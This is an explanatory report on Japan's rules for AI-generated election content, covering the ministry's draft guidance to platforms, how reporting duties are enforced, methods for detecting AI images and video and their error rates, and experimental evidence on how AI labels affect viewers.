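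The contact desk could be the most useful item for a small campaign, because a complaint through the ordinary reporting button may wait in a queue for days. A candidate should find out before notification day which platforms have such a desk and what proof of identity it requires.

Taku Yamazoe asked in committee whether "necessary measures" include limits on what users earn from views. In the section on payments, the ministry recommends such limits and asks platforms that pay by views to change their payment conditions where necessary to reduce the "financial incentive" to spread harmful material.

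A platform could stop payments only for harmful videos, which requires someone to decide which ones are harmful. Or it could suspend payments for all election videos during the campaign. That would avoid arguments about truth and could start on notification day, but journalists and honest commentators would lose income too. The draft leaves both options open.

### What platforms should do about AI-made material

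The parties dropped their plan to require platforms by law to label AI-generated content, so the platforms now face only the recommendations in the draft guideline.

The ministry recommends that platforms set rules on how people may use AI-generated content. For example, a company could copy the test in Article 142-5 into its terms of service for Japan and require a label on any realistic AI image or video in a campaign. It could then act against an unlabelled video as a breach of its own rules, without waiting for anyone to interpret the Public Offices Election Act.

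Platforms should also build a setting that lets users easily show that they used AI. For services that already have one, the best change would be to display a tag on the post itself, on every device, whenever a user turns the setting on.

The ministry also recommends that platforms look for AI-generated material themselves and show users a warning, even when the poster has not labelled it. The recommendation covers only material liable to harm the fairness of an election, such as false information about a candidate.

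As a result, the posts that need a label and the posts that should get a warning overlap only partly:

| Unlabelled material | Did the poster have to label it? | Should the platform add an AI warning? |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's AI-made photograph of a smiling family | Yes | Probably not, since it is unlikely to harm the election |
| A realistic AI video of a rival taking a bribe, posted by a campaign | Yes | Yes |
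| The same video, posted only to earn money from views | Perhaps not | Yes |
| An AI copy of a candidate's voice, with no picture | No | Unclear |
| A real speech cut by hand to reverse its meaning | No | No, but other measures could apply |

It is unclear whether the warnings apply to cloned voices, because the ministry's heading refers to AI-generated content in general, while Akinai describes the warnings as covering images and video. A platform that wants to reduce harm has no good reason to leave voices out.

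An AI label also doesn't show whether a video's message is true. A candidate may use AI honestly to show how a new park would look, while a rival may use it to show a crime that never happened. If both videos carry the same label, viewers have to work out the difference themselves. The ministry separately recommends putting warnings on posts that fact-checkers have rated as probably false. This would help with the second video, although the rating may arrive late in a short campaign.

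All of this depends on detecting AI material reliably, but current methods miss some fakes and flag some genuine footage. A warning on a real video could hurt a candidate as much as a missing warning on a fake one. Platforms would be sensible to let candidates challenge a warning through the contact desk.

### Why the ministry leaves so much to the platforms

The draft guideline does not list examples of posts that would harm an election, although guidelines normally give examples. The ministry explains that if it named some kinds of information, people might think everything else was acceptable. Companies might also take the examples as a request to act against such posts, and remove too much.

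It makes one small exception, taken from answers in the Diet. Malicious attacks on candidates, including sitting politicians, can count if they contain false or distorted facts that threaten the fairness of the election. This condition excludes criticism that is merely harsh, though some people may understandably find the example self-serving because sitting politicians wrote the law.

The ministry also warns against removing posts when other means would work, because this could restrict expression too much. Platforms should not discriminate against particular users or opinions without a good reason. The ministry considers it desirable for them to publish their criteria in advance and tell the people affected what they did and why.

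Article 27 of the Platform Act already requires a designated platform that removes a post to tell the person who posted it about the removal and the reason without delay, or to make this information easy for them to find, with some exceptions. Article 27 gives no such right to someone whose video gets a warning or a lower ranking. This matters in an election because a candidate may not notice that a platform is showing their posts to fewer people.

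The draft is cautious because the sponsors decided to let companies choose their own measures. The ministry says officials should think carefully before investigating a particular measure or giving guidance on it. It also promises to base any later revision on what the cross-party council agrees.

This caution reduces the risk that a minister will pressure platforms to remove criticism of the government. But it also leaves companies to decide what harms an election, and they are reluctant to judge disputed claims, as Google, LY Corporation, Meta, TikTok and X showed in written answers to one of the ministry's expert panels on 15 October 2026. The questions were about disasters and posts that infringe people's rights, but many of the same problems come up in elections. Akinai's *Five Social Media Giants Differ on Removing Defamation* (2026) summarises the answers.

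All five companies said there was no type of post they would remove only after a court ruling. They were willing to remove insults that broke their own rules, but most found it hard to judge whether a damaging claim was unlawful. Google pointed out that even courts take a long time over such cases and sometimes disagree. LY Corporation reported that people had gone to court to get posts removed from five of its services in 32 cases, and that the courts had ordered removal in only nine.

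The platforms handle a candidate's complaint differently. LY Corporation removes posts that may infringe someone's rights if they meet its removal criteria. TikTok reviews each complaint under Japanese law, even if the post does not break its own rules. Meta also assesses such complaints, and asks a designated specialist when it cannot decide. X does not rule on the truth of disputed statements. If a post does not break X's rules, X acts on a valid court order or similar legal process, and normally hides the post only in the country concerned.

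A candidate who tells X only that a bribery video is defamatory may have to wait for a court. The candidate would do better to argue that the video also breaks X's own rules, such as those on deceptive media. The new duty in Article 27-2 does not force X to change how it handles such complaints, because it could choose other measures, such as giving official information more prominence.

Detecting unlabelled AI material is also difficult because a platform has to examine many posts from people who have done nothing wrong. Google answered that, according to the ministry's commentary on the Platform Act, the act's limits on liability make clear that companies have no duty to monitor everything that passes through their services. X defined such monitoring as actively and continuously checking all or nearly all users' posts for unlawful or inappropriate material. Scanning every upload for signs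 of AI would come close to meeting that definition.

Google thought the important question was whether a company makes such checks voluntarily or because the law requires them. This may be another reason for making detection a recommendation. Most of LY Corporation's removals happen before any user complains, so its answer suggests that companies will scan posts willingly when they see a need. However, some of what it removes this way, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal whoever posts it. An AI video of a candidate may be lawful satire or a crime, depending on what it shows and how people understand it.

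### What the government can enforce

Article 28 of the Platform Act already requires designated platforms to publish a report every year. Under rules from 2025, the report includes how many removal requests the company accepted and refused, how many posts it removed with AI, and how many of its moderators understand Japanese. The amendment adds the election measures to this list. The company must also assess its own performance.

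A draft regulation published with the guideline requires the company to describe the measures it took and their results. On a form drawn up by the ministry, the company states which of the nine kinds each measure belongs to and describes it. The company should give numbers "as far as possible" and be as critical and objective as it can about its own work.

Publishing the report is compulsory, and Akinai sets out what the minister can do if a company fails to publish:

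1. The minister can ask the company for information, as far as this is necessary to enforce the duty to publish. A company that does not answer, or answers falsely, risks a fine of up to 500,000 yen.
2. If the minister finds a breach of the duty to publish, he can recommend that the company correct it.
3. If the company ignores the recommendation without good reason, he can order it to comply.
4. If the company still refuses, the person responsible faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. The company faces a fine of up to 100 million yen.

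These steps apply to the report, not to the measures it describes. A platform that did nothing about election fakes in 2027 and admitted this in its report would break Article 27-2, which carries no penalty, but would probably meet its duty to publish. It would face less legal risk than a platform that took excellent measures but refused to describe them.

A report that says only "we took appropriate steps" would fall short of the draft regulation, which asks for specific measures and results. But it would be difficult to punish a platform that describes its measures properly and gives few figures, because the ministry only calls figures desirable.

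The maximum fine is also small for a company like Google or Meta. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the EU's Digital Services Act, well over a hundred times the Japanese maximum. Bad publicity and the wish to stay on good terms with the ministry will probably matter more to these companies than the fine.

Japan's experience with fraudulent advertising suggests that companies may disclose little voluntarily. The ministry monitors how large social media companies deal with investment adverts that impersonate famous people. In November 2026 four of them gave inadequate information about what they had removed, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Impersonation Scam Adverts* (2026). Asked about this on 17 November, the internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, said he would keep encouraging voluntary improvement. He will have stronger powers over the election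 reports, because the law requires companies to publish them, but it is not yet clear whether he or his successors would use those powers.

### Whether outsiders could check the reports

Furuta finds the draft guideline's recommendations convincing and accepts that strict government rules could make people afraid to speak. He objects that nobody outside the companies will be able to tell whether the measures worked. A platform can count how many accounts it stopped paying, but that figure does not show how the information reaching voters changed. Furuta argues that independent people need to examine the data to determine that reliably.

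Suppose a platform states that it put warnings on 400 AI-made videos during the unified local elections of April 2027. Readers could not tell from that figure whether it caught nearly all such videos or one in twenty, whether the warnings went up within an hour or after most people had already watched, or whether some of the 400 were genuine footage. The company could work out the timing from its own records, but outsiders would need to examine a sample of all election videos to estimate how many it missed.

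#### The study of the Okinawa governor's race

During the 2026 election for governor of Okinawa, the *Ryukyu Shimpo* brought together six regional papers for one such examination, a study of YouTube videos about the race. The study covered the period from notification day to the close of voting. Yuya Shibuya, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, helped collect the data.

People posted 7,819 videos about the election in that time, which received 182.73 million views. That is more than 120 views for each of Okinawa's roughly 1.5 million inhabitants, so many viewers must have lived elsewhere or watched a large number of videos. The official accounts of the two main candidates, Denny Tamaki and Genta Koja, received about 1.5% of the views, so voters who followed the race on YouTube were mostly watching other people talk about the candidates.

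The reporters then split the 100 most-viewed videos among themselves and watched them. Sixty were negative about Tamaki, none were positive about him, and none were negative about Koja. Furuta, who reports these results in his newsletter, says that without this kind of analysis people would have had only their impressions to rely on.

The imbalance is striking, but negative videos are not necessarily false. Tamaki was the sitting governor, and people usually have more to criticise in someone who has held office. The reporters looked at only 100 of the 7,819 videos, so the less popular ones may have been more balanced. The figures do not show how many videos were AI-made, whether YouTube recommended the hostile ones more often, or whether any of them changed a vote.

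Even so, the study gives a useful baseline for judging the platforms' measures. If the same papers repeated it in 2027, they could see whether official accounts had a larger share of the views after YouTube gave them more prominence. But only YouTube would be able to see which accounts it had stopped paying, which videos it had ranked lower, and how many people had seen a warning.

#### Researchers' access to data

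This kind of research is becoming harder. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and fact-checkers had relied on to track how posts spread, and data from X has become very expensive. Shibuya told Furuta that the worst result would be if nobody could find out what was happening.

The companies' written answers of 15 October offered little help. TikTok said its tools for researchers are available in the United States, Europe and Brazil, but not currently in Japan. X pointed to its paid data service and to the public data from Community Notes, the feature that lets users add context to other people's posts. That data would be useful for studying the notes, but researchers could learn little from it about what voters saw. Furuta considers these answers insufficient.

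Japan has no law that gives researchers access to platforms' data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives access to researchers who pass a vetting process, but that access has been slow, and the European Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A Japanese rule would therefore need some means of enforcement, which the parties were unwilling to include for the platforms' other measures.

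Giving researchers access to data raises fewer problems for free expression than ordering platforms to remove posts, since it leaves everything online. It does raise privacy problems, especially with data about who watched what, so a sensible rule would limit access to totals or require researchers to protect personal details. People who fear that platforms remove too much could also use the results to check how often platforms removed lawful posts.

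The draft guideline recommends that platforms analyse election information with academics and research organisations. A company could follow this recommendation by opening its data to several independent teams, or by hiring one institute and publishing only favourable findings. TikTok could extend its existing research tools to Japan before the April elections.

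## Finding AI material that carries no label

The draft guideline recommends that platforms look for unlabelled AI material, and newsrooms and election offices will sometimes want to do the same. They can read provenance data attached to the file, look for an invisible watermark added by an AI company's software, or run a classifier, a program that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. Provenance data and watermarks help only if the maker used a tool that adds them. A classifier can judge almost any file but makes many more mistakes.

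### Signed provenance data

The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped to found. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describes a package of signed statements that travels with the file, much like the tamper-evident record that Utah requires of campaigns. Using C2PA's own example of a photograph, it works like this:

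1. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as which device took it. An AI image generator would instead write that AI made the picture.
2. The camera computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone changes the picture. This ties the statements to that one picture.
3. It lists the statements and signs the list with a digital credential.
4. It stores the whole package, called a manifest, in the image file. Editing software can later add a signed record of what it changed.
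5. A program that checks the file verifies the signature, then the individual statements.

A valid manifest proves who signed its statements and that nobody has altered them or the picture since, but not that the statements are true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that whether to believe them depends on how far you trust the signer. If a large AI company signs a manifest stating that its software generated the picture, a platform has very good evidence that the picture is AI-made. When someone has only edited a real photograph, the manifest can list the edits, which helps in deciding whether the change was minor under Article 142-5.

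A missing signed manifest proves almost nothing about whether a file is AI-made, because many cameras and AI tools don't add one and some social media services remove it from uploaded files. Older, unsigned metadata is much weaker evidence than a manifest because anyone can rewrite it.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive an upload that deletes the data attached to the file. The best-known is Google's SynthID. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), after Google's AI model has finished a picture, a program called an encoder adds a pattern of slight changes that people can't easily see. A decoder later checks the picture for that pattern. Google has to decide how strong the pattern must be to count as a match, and when the decoder should give no answer.

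A match is strong evidence that a particular company's tools made or altered the picture. It isn't proof, because detection is probabilistic and someone who works out the method could forge the mark. A match also doesn't show how much of the picture AI made or changed. Google adds SynthID to pictures its tools edit as well as those they generate, so a portrait with a reflection removed from the candidate's glasses could carry the same mark as a picture of an invented crowd.

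A missing watermark is much weaker evidence of an image's origin than a detected one. OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its images in 2026, and *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model that people had posted on X. OpenAI's checking tool found the watermark in only 36. Most of the unmarked images were older than the watermark. The tool found it in none of the 145 images posted from 21 to 24 April, but in 13 of the 18 posted on 25 April.

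Each company's checker also recognises only that company's marks. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) reviewed the ones open to the public after the summer of 2026:

| Checker | What it recognises | A known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Gemini) | Images, video and sound from Google's tools | Can miss heavily compressed or edited files |
| OpenAI | Images and sound from OpenAI's tools | Does not accept video |
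| Meta | Images, video and sound from Meta's tools | Missed some of Meta's own images after a common edit |
| TikTok | Images and video from TikTok, CapCut and related apps | Can miss files made before the marks came in |

In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 companies whose tools make AI images, video or sound. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public checker for identifying material made with their tools, although new laws in California and the EU had just begun to require detection tools. Only one company's checker recognised all the test images from its own generator.

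A newsroom could run an anonymous clip through every available checker, find nothing, and still have little idea whether it was real. It makes sense to try the checkers first, though, because a match from any of them would largely answer the question in a minute or two.

Young and colleagues recommend combining a watermark with a signed manifest. The watermark would contain a reference number for a stored copy of the manifest, so a checker could recover the manifest if uploading had removed it from the file. They also advise platforms to show the public only high-confidence results, partly because people may add false marks to make real pictures look artificial. In an election, a false mark could discredit a genuine photograph that embarrasses a politician.

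### Whether platforms show what the marks reveal

Even a well-marked file may reach voters without a label if the platform doesn't read the mark and display a label. Indicator tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app generator.

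When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, most platforms had improved:

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Much of the problem seems to be that AI companies and platforms have not coordinated. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, explained that Meta's generator recorded the use of AI in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA manifests. Instagram appeared to read the ordinary field but not the manifests, and LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, so consistent labelling is possible.

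These audits tested material from well-known generators, with no attempt to hide that it was AI-made. Someone trying to deceive voters could choose a tool that adds no marks, so the platforms would probably catch a smaller share of malicious fakes. The audits also left out X and LINE, which are very important in Japanese campaigns.

The figures may improve by the April elections. According to Young and colleagues, from January 2027 California will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard and to show users what it reveals. The companies could offer the same feature in Japan, though Japanese law doesn't require them to.

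### Classifiers that judge the content

Developers train a classifier on large numbers of real and AI-made examples. Some classifiers look for fine patterns that generators leave in the pixels, while others look for unnatural movement between frames. Some use a general AI model that can also explain its answer in words. The classifier scores each file, and whoever runs it sets the threshold for counting a file as AI-made. Lowering that threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real videos.

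A high score means the file resembles the AI-made examples more than the real ones. It can't show who made the file or prove that AI was involved. A low score may mean that the file is real, that a newer generator made it, or that compression has removed the traces of AI generation.

Researchers often measure classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

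#### From the laboratory to social media

Classifiers do very well on researchers' test sets but much worse on what people share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 hours of video and 1,975 images that people flagged as possible fakes in 2024, on social media or through a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The best freely available video detector had an AUC of 0.96 on older test sets but only 0.63 on this material. The best commercial tools correctly classified 82% of the images and 78% of the videos. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts are at least 90% accurate.

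Some of that gap came from poor settings. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned one of the weaker free image detectors more carefully, and it reached 81%, almost as good as the best commercial tool.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to an election office's needs, using 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents, mostly American. The best commercial tool classified 94% of the images correctly. The three commercial tools that accepted video classified only 45% to 77% of the videos correctly. Because most of the videos were fake, a program that called every one fake would have scored about 82%. The tools could partly tell real from fake, but their standard thresholds suited this material badly, and an ordinary user has no way to choose a better one.

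Campaign videos have several features that make detection harder. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one detector's accuracy fell from 99% on laboratory material to 69% on clips from social media. Subtitles, watermarks and comments scrolling across the picture lowered accuracy. The share of real faces that one detector classified as fake also rose from 27% to 39% after heavy skin smoothing, which is often applied to candidates' portraits.

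Compression does even more damage. Services usually compress uploaded videos, so a clip that has passed through several has lost much of its fine detail. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, simulated this with 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-made or AI-edited, and ran 18 detectors on them. When allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of the real videos, the best detector caught 14% of the fakes. In a separate test, that detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5, the level of random guessing, within five rounds of compression.

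Liu and colleagues designed the collection to be difficult and tested only detectors that anyone can download, so a platform with its own system and access to the original upload might do better. But *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reported a similar problem. A group of detectors built on general AI models caught 46% of generated videos before simulated sharing on social media and 1.4% afterwards, as they increasingly classified everything as real. A platform that relied on them would get few warnings and might wrongly conclude that there were few fakes.

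Many video detectors look only at the picture, so they cannot detect cloned voices. The best commercial audio detector that Chandra and colleagues tested was right 89% of the time, but that figure is probably too high, because they had used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. Detectors that they retrained on the new material had two weaknesses that matter for Japanese campaign videos. They were about 7 percentage points less accurate on languages other than English, and 18 points less accurate when music was playing.

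### False alarms during a short campaign

The accuracy figures can make a detector seem more useful than it would be in an election, because nearly all of these collections contain a high proportion of fakes, while most campaign videos on a real platform are probably genuine.

Suppose people post 100,000 videos during a campaign, slightly more than they posted on YouTube in February 2026, and 2% are AI-made and unlabelled. Suppose also that a detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

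| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI videos | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| All other videos | 98,000 | 4,900 | 93,100 |
| Together | 100,000 | 6,700 | 93,300 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged videos, about 27%, are unlabelled AI videos. The detector wrongly flags just one in twenty of the other videos it checks, but those outnumber the unlabelled AI videos 49 to 1.

This imaginary detector is also far better than any that Liu and colleagues tested. Their best one, set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, would find about 280 of the 2,000 AI videos and wrongly flag 980 real ones, so only 22% of its warnings would be right. For nine warnings in ten to be right, a detector that found 1,800 of the AI videos could wrongly flag only 200 real videos, or 0.2% of all the real ones.

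The share of correct warnings depends heavily on how common AI videos are. If they made up 20% of all videos, about 82% of the original detector's warnings would be correct. Nobody knows how common they are in Japan, so a platform can't tell in advance how far to trust its warnings.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used an OpenAI model to look for AI-made images among 104,562 that American candidates had published between 2023 and 2025. The model flagged 6.1% of them. In an earlier trial on 340 images, half of them AI-made, it had wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real ones. At that rate, it would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if all of them were real. Its false-alarm rate on the campaign images must therefore have been lower than in the trial, but many of the flagged images could still have been real.

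Two of the researchers then checked 505 flagged posts on X and found no AI disclosure from the candidate or the platform on any of them. Some of those candidates probably had nothing to disclose, so 505 is probably too high a count of hidden AI use.

#### What platforms can safely automate

If a platform automatically put a "made with AI" warning on all 6,700 videos in the illustration, 4,900 of the warnings would be false. Some of those videos would be genuine recordings of candidates speaking, and a rival could share the warning as proof that the speech never happened. Many voters who came across a similar false claim about the Centrist crowd video in February believed it.

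*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) argues that people should be able to review and correct a detector's result, because a mistaken flag casts doubt on honest work and leaves its maker to prove how they made it. In a town election with five days of campaigning, a correction on the fourth day would come too late for many voters.

A softer warning, such as "this video may contain AI", would be more accurate but not much more helpful. It would still appear mostly on videos made without AI, and voters might learn to ignore it.

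The platform could have staff check each flagged video before showing a warning. At five minutes each, 6,700 videos would take about 560 hours, or 14 people working eight-hour days throughout a five-day campaign. Five minutes is optimistic, because watching the video often isn't enough to tell whether it's real. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 225 volunteers, including 13 AI specialists, judged 22 clips and were right only 55% of the time. They mistook about a third of the real clips for fakes, and the specialists did no better than the students. Reliable checking requires finding the original recording or someone who was there, which can take hours.

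A valid manifest from a known AI company, or a clear watermark match, is reliable enough for platforms to tag material automatically, as long as the tag states only that someone used an AI tool. A classifier's score is better used to decide which videos staff should examine first, starting with those spreading fastest. Many little-watched fakes would remain unlabelled, but staff would focus on the videos where a mistake could affect the most voters.

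Once staff have confirmed that a video is fake, the platform can look for copies by fingerprinting. It computes a code from the video's content and compares it with the codes of other uploads. Unlike the hash in a C2PA manifest, this code stays much the same after small changes, so the platform can find a copy that someone has compressed or slightly trimmed. Fingerprinting sometimes matches different videos by mistake, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person check the matches. Checking them is much less work than judging every suspicious video from scratch.

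Candidates can prepare for false alarms by keeping the original files of their speeches and adverts, with a note of where and when they recorded them and which AI tools they used. An election office without forensic staff should be cautious about announcing that a video is AI-made when its only evidence is a classifier's result. It can ask the person who posted the video for the original file and pass the case to experienced fact-checkers.

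## What experiments show about labels

An AI label might show viewers that someone used AI, make them less likely to believe a false claim, or make them less likely to share a post or be swayed by it. Article 142-5 requires only that viewers can see the use of AI. But the parties passed it to protect elections from false information, so labels' effects on belief and behaviour matter too.

Researchers have tested all these effects, mostly in the United States and Europe. They typically assign people at random to see the same post with or without a label, then compare their answers. They often report the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If 100 people who saw no label were lined up from weakest to strongest belief in a claim, a drop of 0.14 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about 44th place.

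### Whether viewers notice and understand a label

Labels that mention AI help people understand how an image was made. For *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Some posts had a small banner below the image.

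People who saw an "AI-Generated" label rated it 0.38 standard deviations more helpful for understanding how the image was made than people who saw a "False" label rated theirs. A label that described the image as "edited or digitally altered", without mentioning AI, scored 0.30 lower than the AI label.

New York University's Center on Technology Policy found something similar with political advertisements, as its researcher Scott Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants watched advertisements for invented candidates in county elections, with Michigan's required label, Florida's, or none. Michigan's label uses the phrase "manipulated by technical means" and doesn't mention AI. Most people who saw it guessed that the makers had used something like ordinary video editing, as did people who saw no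 label. A Japanese label that reads only "edited image" would probably cause the same misunderstanding, which AIで加工 ("altered with AI") avoids.

Viewers don't always notice labels. Many in the New York University experiment didn't see them, and some of Wittenberg's participants said they had missed the banner at first. The research company MediaScience tested labels on commercial video advertisements, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. Even with the best format, a text label that stayed on screen throughout, only 49% of viewers knew that AI had been used. The figure was 46% when a short text label appeared early.

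### Belief in false claims

Wittenberg and colleagues also asked people how far they believed the false claim that each image supported. Every label lowered belief. In the October experiment, the plain AI label did the least. In December, however, mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations on average, at least as much as stating that the image was altered (0.12) or could mislead people (0.14). The table shows three of the October labels and two December labels that combined both kinds of information:

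| Label on a misleading AI image | Drop in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" (October 2023) | 0.14 |
| "False" (October 2023) | 0.23 |
| "Manipulated" (October 2023) | 0.27 |
| Altered, and could mislead people (December 2023) | 0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead people (December 2023) | 0.34 |

The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance, but the difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" probably was not. Even the strongest label in the table would move someone in the middle of the line of 100 only to about 37th place.

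All of those images were misleading, so people who distrusted anything with a label would have seemed to judge better. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that could detect such distrust. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, with six posts for each combination of a true or false claim and an AI-made or ordinary image. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" in the top right corner of every AI-made image, and a third saw labels with deliberate mistakes.

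When a false claim came with an AI image, people correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not, so the label changed about three judgments in every hundred. The participants were experienced survey-takers who knew they had to judge each claim, which may be why they rejected so many without a label. People scrolling through videos are less careful, so a label could help them more, but they are also less likely to notice it.

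Experiments with text have had similar results, with some exceptions. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label lowered belief in a headline about a third as much as a "false" label did. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative sample of British adults rated an article as less accurate when it was labelled. But Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, tested labels on accurate and inaccurate articles and found no significant effect on belief or willingness to share.

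### Fake videos that influence people who know they are fake

The results are less encouraging for video, the form that most worried Japan's politicians in February 2026. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a 60-second fake video for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In it, an invented local official, seemingly filmed in secret in a bar, admits taking a bribe. Before watching, some viewers read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A comparison group watched a version in which background noise covered the confession.

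Afterwards, people rated the man's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty) and explained their answers. These are the results from the second experiment, with 275 Americans:

| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Fake confession, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Fake confession, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Fake confession, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
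| Confession covered by noise | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The specific warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect on the guilt rating, a large change for one sentence of text, although each group had only 34 to 48 people. Nearly half of those who read this warning still treated the confession as evidence. Of the 47 people who had read either warning and said the video was fake, 21 still relied on it to judge him guilty, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this. A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a vegan influencer's confession to eating meat and produced a similar result.

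It is hard to know how much of this would happen in an election. The official was made up for the experiment, so viewers had almost nothing else to go on, and some may have treated the video as part of a story in which he really was corrupt. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule this out. Voters often know something about a real candidate, and they may hear the candidate's denial.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two British experiments, each with 1,250 people. Participants read background on a hit-and-run crash, including statements from a witness and a local politician. Most then watched a fake podcast clip in which a woman named the politician as the driver. The warning said the clip had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false", and it stayed on screen by itself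 for at least five seconds.

People who read the warning thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely to be guilty than people who never saw the clip did. In the second experiment, the researchers added a voice-over that described the woman as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the voice-over together removed only about half of the clip's effect.

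Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep relying on a false accusation after a warning because the warning leaves them without another explanation of what happened. If they are right, a candidate targeted by a fake bribery video should get it labeled and also give voters another account to believe, such as footage of the candidate opening a school that afternoon.

The University of Tokyo's *Research on the Spread of False Information and Cognitive Characteristics in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a report for the internal affairs ministry, describes an online experiment with 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India. The researchers compared a prominent warning message with the modest kind of AI label that most services now use. They asked participants to rate the accuracy of videos on a seven-point scale and also measured how unsure participants felt.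 They concluded that the modest labels did little to make viewers more wary and may not be enough to stop them from accepting false information. The ministry received the report in March 2026, four months before the Diet passed a law that relies on such labels.

### Sharing and persuasion

AI labels do very little to stop people from sharing posts. In Wittenberg's experiments, they lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The "False" and "Manipulated" labels did reduce willingness to share in the October experiment. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe earlier research on ten AI label designs, none of which changed how much people engaged with posts.

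Participants in these studies said what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. But the result is plausible, because people share things for reasons other than believing them. In the internal affairs ministry's survey, the most common reason for passing on false claims was that they were surprising, and a video of a politician dancing may be just as surprising with a label.

AI labels also seem to do little to make an argument less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant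 difference, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

This makes sense, since an argument for paying athletes is no worse because a machine wrote it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* points out that the messages were factual and logical, which may have made them unusually resistant to doubts about AI. A realistic picture persuades differently, by seeming to prove that something happened. Still, if a candidate uses a labelled AI scene of a flooded street to argue for better defences, the argument will probably keep most of its force.

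### What a label does to the candidate who uses it

Labels may hurt a candidate's reputation more than they weaken the advertisement's argument. In the New York University experiment, more than 1,000 participants rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their advertisements carried AI labels, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Brennen told Marketplace that the effects were small, partly because many people missed the labels. People gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party and candidates with no clear party, but not necessarily to those from the opposing party. He thought this was because they had already rated opposing candidates so low.

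In attack advertisements, the label lowered people's opinion of the attacker and left their opinion of the target unchanged. A Japanese campaign that labels a realistic AI video of a rival may therefore hurt its own image without changing the rival's. That gives the campaign a reason not to make the video, but also a reason to leave off the label if it does.

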